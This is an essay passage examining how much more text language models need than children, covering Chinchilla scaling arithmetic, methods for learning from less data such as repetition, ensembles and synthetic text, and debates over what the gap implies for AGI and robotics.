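The best-known scaling law for language models comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model they then built to its specifications. The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's average prediction error per token on text it hasn't seen. N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The term A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to limited data.

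In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues from this formula that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With a fixed budget, a model that is 1 per cent larger must therefore train on about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The extra parameters reduce the size term by α per cent of its value, and the missing text increases the data term by β per cent of its value. At the best split of the budget these changes cancel out, so

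α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size term is then β/α times the data term. Now let N grow without limit, so that the size term disappears. The data term can grow to 1 + β/α times its old value before the error is back where it started. This happens when the amount of text has shrunk by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.3392 and β at 0.2849, which gives 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give 7.1. Raising or lowering β by its standard error of 0.02 changes the result only to 6.9 or 7.4.

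A seven- or eightfold saving is small compared with the word gap, which ranges from thousands-fold to about a millionfold. It would reduce the gap between GPT-3 and a four-year-old from 14,000-fold to about 1,700-fold, and the gap for Qwen 3 from a millionfold to about 120,000-fold. A model as large as the brain would save even less. With 20 times as many parameters, it would still need about a quarter as much text, according to the corrected formula.

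### How far to trust the formula

Patel says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and the saving does stay finite for any positive exponents. But its size depends heavily on them. Halving both exponents would square the saving, from a factor of about 7 to about 50. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that choices in training the models and fitting the curve can significantly change the conclusions. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against several kinds of change and found its advice on balancing model size and data robust.

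The calculation also assumes that the model starts at the best size for the computation available, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 5 trillion parameters would need 100 trillion tokens, which is consistent with Patel's figures for frontier models. But developers often train smaller models for much longer, because they are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula implies that an infinitely large model could reach the same error with about 170 times less text, because much of the small model's text only makes up for its size. The small model's corpus is 420,000 times what a four-year-old hears, so the infinitely large model would still need about 2,500 times as much text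 as the child hears.

Applying the formula to a brain is a long extrapolation. A four-year-old has heard about 36 million tokens, or less than one for every two million synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left five results out of their main fit because the formula predicted them badly. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and the models did worse than predicted, for reasons that remain unclear. The formula is therefore a poor guide to a child's brain, where the ratio of tokens to synapses is less than a millionth of 0.4.

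Patel's argument also relies on the size and data terms being added together. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that couples them. On one large set of training runs, this law predicted the results of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error. Coupling the terms could change the estimated saving in data, but there is no obvious reason for it to raise that saving to a factor of thousands.

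The most important assumption is that the training method stays the same. A better method could lower B, and even a modest reduction would save a lot of text. With the corrected exponent, halving B would cut the text needed by a factor of nearly seven. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". If so, the question is whether using more computation on the same text can move models onto a better curve.

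### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla formula treats every token as new, but a model can train on its corpus for more than one complete pass, or epoch. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. After about 40, further repetition brought rapidly diminishing returns.

Chai and Xiong measured this more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026). They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated text for up to 16 epochs, and others on new text, to find how much new text would produce the same error. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in those trained on 300. At that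 average, five epochs produce the same error as one pass through three times as much text, and ten epochs the same as one pass through five and a half times as much.

Repeating the corpus works less well as models get larger. With the corpus held fixed, the best number of epochs, or passes through the corpus, fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. For a corpus of half a billion tokens, more than twice Patel's figure for a person by adulthood, Chai and Xiong predict that a model with only 164 million parameters, trained for about five epochs, would have the lowest error. Within the range they tested, using more computation than that made the model's predictions worse because it began to overfit, learning accidental details of its corpus that don't help with new text. Under ordinary training, then, a brain-sized network given only as many words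 as a child receives should do badly.

### Many models instead of one

Kim and colleagues showed that the usual training settings partly cause overfitting. They limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text, matching Patel's estimate for a person, but set no limit on computation. With the usual settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even when they chose the best number of epochs for each.

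They then strengthened weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if training keeps reinforcing it. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual strength. With that change, bigger models were consistently better. The 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what ordinary training would achieve with 2.09 times as much text. By extrapolation, an infinitely large model would match only 2.29 times as much, so the 1.4-billion-parameter model already had most of the benefit of size.

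Averaging the predictions of a group of models, called an ensemble, helped more. The models differ only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they read the text, and each probably learns somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Kim and colleagues estimate a limit of 5.17 for infinitely many models of infinite size, though this estimate rests on several layers of extrapolation. Extrapolating in the same way, they found reductions of more than fivefold for corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens. The baseline could already repeat its text, so these reductions are in addition to those from repetition.

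They report a much larger saving in data, 17.5-fold, for further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens beat one model trained on 73 billion with the standard settings. But all of these models started from an existing Llama model that had learned from a huge corpus, and some of the improvement came from better settings rather than the ensemble. The result is useful to developers but shows little about learning from scratch.

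Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) also found in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* that ensembles delay the point at which further epochs do harm. In their mathematical model, if the data is fixed, more computation brings the error closer to a limit but can't bring it below that limit.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest saving so far at this scale in *q0*. They trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is within BabyLM's limit. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and saved a copy at the end of each cycle. The high rate moved the model towards a different solution, and the low rate let it settle there. After an initial period, each copy also learned to match the predictions of the one before. The researchers used a separate sample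 of text to set how much each copy counted in the final average.

After 960 epochs in total, this group of models matched what the baseline would achieve with about 12.9 times as much text. After 256 epochs, a simpler ensemble had already matched what the baseline would achieve with about ten times as much. The researchers' own company, Q Labs, set up the benchmark, and the baseline is fairly ordinary, so outside replication would be welcome.

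With the 12.9-fold saving, training on 100 million tokens is as effective as training on 1.3 billion would be without it. But 1.3 billion tokens is still almost 400 times less than GPT-3's corpus, and the models' abilities are limited accordingly. The best model answered 49 per cent of the questions on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. A twelve-year-old who has heard about as many words as the models were trained on would presumably do much better, helped by everything the child has learned from besides words.

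### Making more text from the same text

A model can also write more training text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched a corpus for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They trained a model to write one document of a pair when given the other, used it to generate new documents from the whole corpus, and trained a new model on the real and generated documents together. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes little use of what related documents have in common.

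Researchers trained models of 3 billion parameters on a mix of real text and invented documents in two experiments, one with 10 billion tokens of real text and the other with 50 billion. They compared these models with one trained on the same real text 20 times and one trained on 20 times as much real text. The invented documents worked better than repetition in both experiments. On question-answering tests, they produced up to about 60 per cent of the gain from the extra real text, according to a published summary of the results.

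Each addition to a corpus helps less than the one before, so the method was worth less than 12 times as much text. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, 60 per cent of the gain from a 20-fold increase corresponds to a sixfold increase at most. The search for related documents also used a model trained elsewhere, which may have brought in a little outside knowledge.

The training on moving grid patterns, which seemed to speed up later learning from text, now looks less promising. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found the benefit in models of up to 3 billion parameters, the largest of which was trained on 98 billion tokens of text.

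Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model. At first they found a similar benefit, and the patterns improved the model's predictions by 5.4 per cent on a standard measure. They then changed the scale of some of the random numbers with which training begins. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0 per cent, and the patterns no longer gave an advantage.

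The patterns still helped when Stern and colleagues added them to only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion. When adding the patterns and rereading the text used the same amount of computation, rereading was better even at 100 million tokens. Their largest model had 881 million parameters, so they haven't ruled out a benefit at the 3 billion that Lee and colleagues reached. But they did show that a weak baseline can make a new method look like a more efficient way to learn.

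| Method | Saving in text | Real text used | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, five epochs (Chai and Xiong) | about 3-fold | varied | up to 361 million parameters |
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 2.09-fold | 200 million tokens | 1.4 billion |
| Ensemble of five (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75-fold | 200 million tokens | 1.4 billion each |
| Linked copies, 960 epochs (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9-fold | 100 million tokens | 1.8 billion each |
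| Invented documents (Yang and colleagues) | at most about 6-fold (inferred) | 10 and 50 billion tokens | 3 billion |
| Grid patterns (Lee and colleagues) | 1.3- to 1.6-fold, disputed | up to 98 billion tokens | up to 3 billion |

The savings in the table shouldn't be multiplied together, because the baselines differ and several of the methods exploit the same unused structure in the text. The methods do show that a model can reach the same performance with less text. Developers had little reason to look for such methods while new text was plentiful, so there are probably more savings to find. But none of the savings in the table is close to a thousandfold.

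### Learning from imagined experience

Computation can also replace experience in games and other tasks that involve taking actions. A system first learns a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after an action. It can then practise on the model's predictions instead of playing every game for real.

EfficientZero V2 does this for Atari games. It summarizes the state of a game as a list of numbers and learns to predict how the list and the score will change after each possible action. Before each move, it tries a sample of actions in this model and searches mostly among the promising ones. It also revisits earlier play and uses what it has learned since to find better moves, so it trains on each real action many times.

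After two hours of play per game, or 100,000 actions, the system scored about 23,000 points on *Demon Attack*, compared with 2,000 for the human baseline. But it scored only 100 on *Private Eye*, compared with nearly 70,000 for people, and 2,000 on *Seaquest*, compared with 42,000. In nine of the 26 games, people scored higher than every learning program in the comparison. Many of these games require long exploration before any reward. A world model learned from aimless play is little help there, because it can't predict what will happen in places the system has never reached.

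Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025, learned to play *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of video recorded by paid players, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. The system learned to generate video of what would happen after an action, then practised inside that video instead of in the real game. Obtaining diamonds in the game takes thousands of decisions in a row, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to do it after learning from recordings alone. It also did better than earlier systems that had learned from 100 times as much data. When the researchers supplied the actions for only 100 of the hours, it still learned most of how actions change the scene.

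This is good evidence that passive video can reduce the amount of practice a learner needs, much as LeCun hopes. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, all of it on one game, and the people in the recordings already knew how to play. The system also used labels in the recordings to identify which events counted as successes. A beginner exploring an unfamiliar world has none of these advantages.

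Language models don't yet have a general equivalent. Developers have built simulated users for a model to talk to, but no one seems to have demonstrated a learned world model that covers anything like the range of tasks people give a chatbot.

### Should imagined practice count as data?

Byrnes argues that comparisons between machines and people should count imagined practice. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, he would find that interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million as a very important fact about how the program learns. He says the same about training a model on the same corpus four times. Such methods matter to a developer who is short of data, but they don't make the program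 learn more from each game or sentence it processes.

He adds that people's imagined practice takes the place of sensory data. Someone replaying a chess game in their head, for example, is probably paying little attention to the room.

Only the real text matters for deciding whether a given amount of text contains enough to learn from, and making 960 passes over it adds nothing to the total. But every pass should count when judging whether a model learns as quickly as a child, as should any replay in the child's brain.

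Replaying experiences during sleep could avoid the trade-off with attention, since a sleeping child takes in little anyway. LeCun's figure of 16,000 waking hours leaves about 19,000 hours of sleep by the age of four. If the brain spent all of them replaying the day at normal speed, the child would go through each waking hour just over twice, counting the original. To match the 960 epochs of Mandal and colleagues, the brain would have to replay everything about 800 times faster than it happened. Byrnes doesn't find it plausible that unconscious simulation runs orders of magnitude faster than real life. Replaying only a few important moments would require less speed, but the brain would then need a way to identify them.

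## What follows for the route to general intelligence?

People draw two different conclusions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from these comparisons. AGI usually means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. LeCun uses the number of bytes a child sees to argue that text is the wrong thing to learn from. Others use the number of words a child hears to argue that current methods learn too inefficiently to reach AGI. Both arguments also need premises that counting bytes or words can't establish.

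### Two arguments, step by step

The argument from bytes goes like this:

1. By the age of four, a child has received about as many bytes through the eyes as the largest training corpora contain.
2. From those bytes the child learns things that general intelligence needs, such as how objects move and what an action will cause.
3. Text leaves these things out, and no system can work them out from text alone.
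4. So a system that only learns to predict text can't reach general intelligence.

The arithmetic supports only the claim about the number of bytes. The conclusion about general intelligence depends on text leaving out something necessary that a learner can't recover from it, and counting bytes can't show whether it does.

The argument from words goes like this:

1. Language models train on thousands to about a million times as many words as a person learns language from.
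2. So current methods are far less sample-efficient than people.
3. General intelligence requires roughly human sample efficiency.
4. So current methods can't produce general intelligence.

Inferring sample efficiency from word counts takes care, because children and models differ in what they start with and in the abilities they end up with. The biggest leap is the claim that general intelligence requires human sample efficiency, since word counts are not evidence for or against it.

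One way to support the claim is to define intelligence as sample efficiency. *The data black hole at the center of AI* offers this as one definition. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* mentions people who think the two are more or less the same, but suggests that "sample efficiency" is a crude label for a tangle of different capabilities. The definition makes the claim true, but only by fixing what the word "intelligence" means. A system that could do every job in an office after extremely inefficient training would not meet the definition, even though it could do the jobs.

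Arguments about the gap often combine four separate questions: whether training is inefficient, whether that limits what a system can eventually do, whether developers will run out of data, and whether inefficient systems could find better methods themselves. The first is easier to answer than the others, and the evidence on it is fairly clear. Pretraining uses vastly more language than a child does, and neither larger models nor any method tried so far makes up more than a small part of the difference. Yet a trained model can learn a small, unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person, so a model that was inefficient to train doesn't necessarily learn slowly afterwards.

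### LeCun's off-ramp

In April 2024, The Next Web quoted LeCun as calling a language model "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he explained the phrase the following year by saying that language models are useful but lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

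He told Mark Zuckerberg that November that he was leaving Meta. His new company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), is based in Paris and has raised over $1 billion to build world models. The Next Web reports that he expects their near-term uses to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines.

The best case for LeCun's view concerns how a system decides what to do in a new situation, and has little to do with quantities of data. As he explains in LeCun and Manyika, a system with a world model can search for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will reach its goal. One example is clearing an unfamiliar dinner table, which any ten-year-old can do in one shot, as LeCun (2024) noted on a Harvard slide. Developers of a language model, by contrast, have to prepare it for the questions people will ask. LeCun says this becomes absurdly expensive as the range of questions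 grows, and that a model can look stupid when someone asks a question outside that range.

Planning can also take a lot of computation. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider. LeCun proposes a hierarchy of models in which the higher levels ignore detail and predict further ahead. Similarly, a person clearing a table decides to take the plates first, then works out how to grip each one. LeCun doesn't claim to have finished such a system, and says the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs.

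Some of LeCun's objections have also weakened. In 2025 he complained that language models use a fixed amount of computation on every response, but many models now write out long chains of reasoning and can use far more on a hard question. Others generate several answers and have a second network choose between them. LeCun acknowledges this, but calls it a very primitive form of search and says that such systems are no longer pure language models.

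LeCun also objects to models that learn from images turned into tokens, so he has to show that the method of prediction is at fault. The shortage of physical detail in text can't establish that. V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that predicting abstract summaries of video can be useful, but it doesn't show that other methods fail, since a network that predicts pixels did better on the recordings from children's cameras.

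LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he doesn't expect it soon, even from his own approach. At the very best, he says, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

### Learning without a team of engineers

In a paper this March, Dupoux, LeCun and a third colleague argue instead that the problem is that current systems don't run their own learning. Engineers collect the data, decide the order of the training stages, and start again when the results disappoint.

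The paper divides learning into System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting and seeing what happens. Children switch between the two without help. A toddler with a new toy may shake it, watch another child play with it, and then try what the other child did. For a language model, engineers fix the order in advance: a huge stage of observation, then a separate stage of reinforcement learning. The proposed System M would handle the switching in a machine, using signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to control what the machine attends to, when it acts and when it replays a memory.

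The three researchers don't think more data of the usual kind would fix this, because real situations include endless rare cases and keep changing. If a model was trained on a company's procedures last year and they changed in January, its output won't reflect the change unless somebody gives it the new procedures or retrains it.

This is a stronger argument than the byte comparison because it would apply however much video a model had watched. Children learn autonomously, and a machine that did so would be very useful, but this doesn't show that a system must learn autonomously to be generally capable. The paper proposes several tests, including how many attempts a system needs to learn a new video game. GPT-6 Astra has done well on a very similar test with its parameters fixed, although it would have to start again if it lost its notes and the record of its earlier play.

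Dupoux and colleagues present System M only as a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away.

### An algorithm nobody has found

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that language models won't become generally intelligent, but he expects their replacement to need much less computing power. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that must be simple enough for the genome to specify. Humans used it to develop farming, science and rockets, although evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these. He concludes that a compact and very general learning method exists, which nobody has yet written as a program.

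Byrnes guesses that this method could train a human-level system from scratch on about one consumer gaming graphics card. That guess depends only slightly on the word gap. In a comment on Knoche's post, Byrnes says the guess comes mainly from estimating how much computation the brain does.

The brain proves that a more sample-efficient method is possible, but not that a less efficient one can't reach the same abilities. It is weaker evidence that the better method would run on modest hardware. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses took one byte to store, they would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming graphics card. Byrnes doesn't accept that synapses correspond to parameters in this way. Knoche thinks that training an AGI will take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer graphics card can supply, because most known ways of training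 on less data use more computation. The disagreement matters for policy because governments could hardly control AGI by controlling data centres if people could build it at home.

Others see the same gap as a reason to expect AGI to take a long time. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists data efficiency as one of six unsolved problems, along with hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalization and reliability. Bouchard concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that nobody can say whether it is 30 years away or 120.

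Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*. It began by imitating 971,000 games between people, which would take 18.5 years to play at ten minutes each. It then played 60,000 years of games against itself, according to Bouchard. Knoche estimates about 13,300 years, based on the number of game steps the training system processed.

But AlphaStar began with random parameters, so it is a poor guide to what a trained model can learn. Bouchard wrote last November that language models had made no progress on any of the six problems, but Astra's results on unfamiliar games look like progress on generalization and on learning from little experience. They don't show continual learning, because Astra's parameters didn't change.

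Knoche originally described Byrnes's and Bouchard's conclusions as nearly opposite, but changed the sentence after Byrnes replied that they seemed very compatible. Byrnes and Bouchard both believe that something fundamental is missing. A missing idea could turn up next year or in 50 years, and the size of the data gap doesn't help predict when.

### Paying for inefficiency

Dwarkesh Patel believes the gap is real and enormous, but he doesn't think developers need to close it to automate a lot of work. If a person had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, nobody would hire them. They would be nearing retirement before they finished, and could then work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model on that code once and let everyone use it.

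If training cost $10 billion and the model handled 100 billion sessions, training would add ten cents to the cost of each. Even a much more wasteful method could pay for itself. Patel says the training costs are spread over billions of sessions, and he takes the labs' growing revenue as a sign that training models on common tasks is worth a great deal.

He is less sure about jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day. In these jobs, poor sample efficiency still limits what a model can do, however cheaply it runs. He counts software engineering among them, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now, largely because AI will make them more productive.

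Knoche thinks most of the gap between people and neural networks comes from unfair comparisons, such as one between an experienced person and an untrained network. He attributes the rest mainly to a few missing components, including world models, better use of old experience, and learning that continues after deployment. He expects researchers to add these mostly by using more computation. In a reply to Byrnes, he argues that the missing components won't look very different from current algorithms.

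He also argues that even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, they could automate jobs quickly, because once a model is trained, the only expense of another copy is the computation to run it. People would keep an advantage in work that costs more to automate than their wages, and in work that changes faster than a model can adapt.

His argument about automation is more convincing than his claim that computation can close the rest of the gap. An employer choosing between a model and a person has no reason to care how much text the model was trained on. The claim about computation is weaker because the largest reduction so far in the data needed to train from scratch on a small corpus is about 13-fold, while the word gap is at least thousands-fold. Building a world model of everyday life may also turn out to be a research problem that computation alone cannot solve.

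### The record to late 2026

Models trained in this inefficient way have made large gains in mathematics, software and AI research. Progress in household robotics has been much slower. In Paris this summer, LeCun pointed out that there were still no domestic robots and no Level 5 cars, which would drive themselves anywhere in any conditions.

The gains are strong evidence that a system can do difficult intellectual work without learning as efficiently as a person. It's still unclear whether such a system could be fully general, because models still do many things badly. But anyone who argues that inefficient learning rules out general intelligence now has to explain why it would do so when it hasn't prevented models from gaining so many other abilities.

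The gains are weaker evidence that predicting text is enough, because the leading systems don't learn only by predicting text. Many also learn from images, and most go through reinforcement learning. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning well, because a program can check a proof or run code. Images probably contribute little to a proof, so success in mathematics does suggest that a model can learn much of some subjects from text. But a model that has attempted millions of problems and received a mark for each has learned from practice as well as from text.

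Evidence about text alone is older and narrower. It includes the BabyLM models, which learn good grammar but not much about the world, and the version of GPT-4 that made reasonable guesses about colours, though that model had probably had some training on human ratings too. None of this comes close to showing whether text prediction alone could produce general intelligence.

The record in robotics fits LeCun's view better. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid robot by remote control within hours. So the robot's body can already do useful work, but it lacks software that can control it as well as a person does. Developers have recorded millions of hours of demonstrations without producing a robot that can do complex, open-ended tasks.

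A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo. At Brown, LeCun criticized AI agents that act without being able to predict the results. A programming agent that can't predict what its code will do can often run it, read the error message and try again. A robot that drops a glass to test whether it will survive the fall can't undo the damage if it breaks.

Dupoux and colleagues see a further difficulty in how robots learn. Children learn partly by watching people whose bodies differ from their own. Most robot training avoids having to deal with this difference by having a person steer the robot directly, so every new skill takes more of someone's time. Researchers have begun to use ordinary videos of people as well, which means they need fewer recordings of steered robots, but they still need some.

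All this supports LeCun's account of the problem more than his proposed solution, since nobody has produced a general household robot by predicting abstract summaries of video either. The delay may also have more ordinary causes, such as limited onboard memory. A car can't wait for a distant data centre when a child runs into the road, so it has to rely on its own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Knoche, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses.

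Machines in the physical world also need to be very reliable. Bouchard argues that driving may require a machine to be right 99.999 per cent of the time, and that each improvement in accuracy takes far more data than the last. Suppose the error rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy would then take 100 times as much data, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take 100 times as much again. Better sample efficiency would reduce the amount of data needed, which is one reason the data gap may matter more for robots than for chatbots.

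### Practice that nobody has recorded

For many skills, text may not contain the data that even an efficient learner would need. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that written records mostly contain descriptions of tasks, commentary and advice, and seldom the steps people took to do them. For most jobs, training on text is therefore like teaching a chess program from commentary without showing it any games. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

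If a better method learns k times as much from each example, D examples are worth as much as k × D were before. But if D is zero, k × D is also zero, no matter how large k is. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to their present level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other skills now lack data in the way programming would have without the internet.

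He doubts that simulations can supply the missing practice. To build a useful one, developers have to know what counts as success, and their measures of it are often poor. He notes that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Some information also doesn't exist until somebody acts. A company can't fully simulate whether people will want a new product, because many of them don't know until they see it and its price.

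Some practice also takes a fixed amount of time. A gardener who learns brilliantly from every mistake still gets only one spring a year.

Reed's argument is persuasive about the need for practice, but it understates how much a system would know beforehand. People start new jobs with no records of the work but plenty of relevant experience. D is rarely zero for a learner that can apply what it knows from elsewhere. Efficiency also matters once practice begins. If one learner needs a week of practice to learn a job, a learner that is 1,000 times less efficient needs 19 years.

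Reed considers a system that learns so well that it masters everything soon after leaving the data centre. He thinks researchers would struggle to build such a system inside the data centre, because they would need varied real problems to tell which learning method was best. He concludes that superintelligence is possible, but will depend on long and expensive use of AI throughout the economy. If so, a company with good records of how it does its work may have more bargaining power than it realizes.

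### Will the data run out?

Dupoux and colleagues mention a possible "data wall", the point at which developers run short of good text, and Bouchard calls the training data for language models nearly exhausted. Such statements deserve some caution, because in 2024 LeCun described a quantity of text as nearly all the public text on the internet, and corpora soon outgrew it. But people don't write fast enough for corpora to keep growing at the rate they have since GPT-3.

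Running short of text would make pretraining harder to improve. Developers could still repeat text, generate more, and use the enormous supply of video. They could also use reinforcement learning, which Patel describes as a way of generating synthetic data because the model trains on its own successful attempts.

This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

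1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt, it has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, the chance of any success falls to 0.1 per cent, and the model will almost certainly learn nothing. Developers pay experts for worked examples partly to raise the chance per attempt enough for practice to be useful.

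The shortage therefore varies widely between subjects. Anyone can generate more arithmetic problems and check the answers in a fraction of a second. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good, and by then the market may have changed.

### Could inefficient models find a better method?

Patel says the leading labs plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He doesn't say whether he thinks this plan will work. Reed quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that perhaps nothing is as significant as being able to use AI for "faster AI research".

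Bouchard says AGI can't invent itself, because people would first have to build an AI system that can invent things. That is true, but the labs' plan includes this step. They need to build a system that is good enough at research, which may be possible without human sample efficiency. LeCun expects AI to remain a tool for scientists for a long time, with people deciding what it should work on. Such a tool could still help find a better learning method.

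Sample efficiency looks like a good problem for current models to work on in one respect, because it is easy to measure. A program can train a small model on 100 million words, test how well it predicts text it hasn't seen, and repeat this with thousands of variations, all inside a data centre. This resembles the checkable work in which inefficiently trained models have improved most.

The measurements can still mislead. Training on moving grid patterns seemed to help a model learn from text, but the benefit disappeared when Stern and colleagues improved the ordinary model they were comparing it with. An automated researcher could find thousands of apparent improvements like this. A method that helps a model learn from text more efficiently might also do nothing for skills that people develop over months at work, and testing those skills would take months.

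So the labs' plan could work despite language models' inefficiency, though success in programming doesn't guarantee that it will. If it did, LeCun might still be right that human-level AI needs a very different design from a language model. But he would be wrong to call language models an off-ramp, because they would have helped to find that design.
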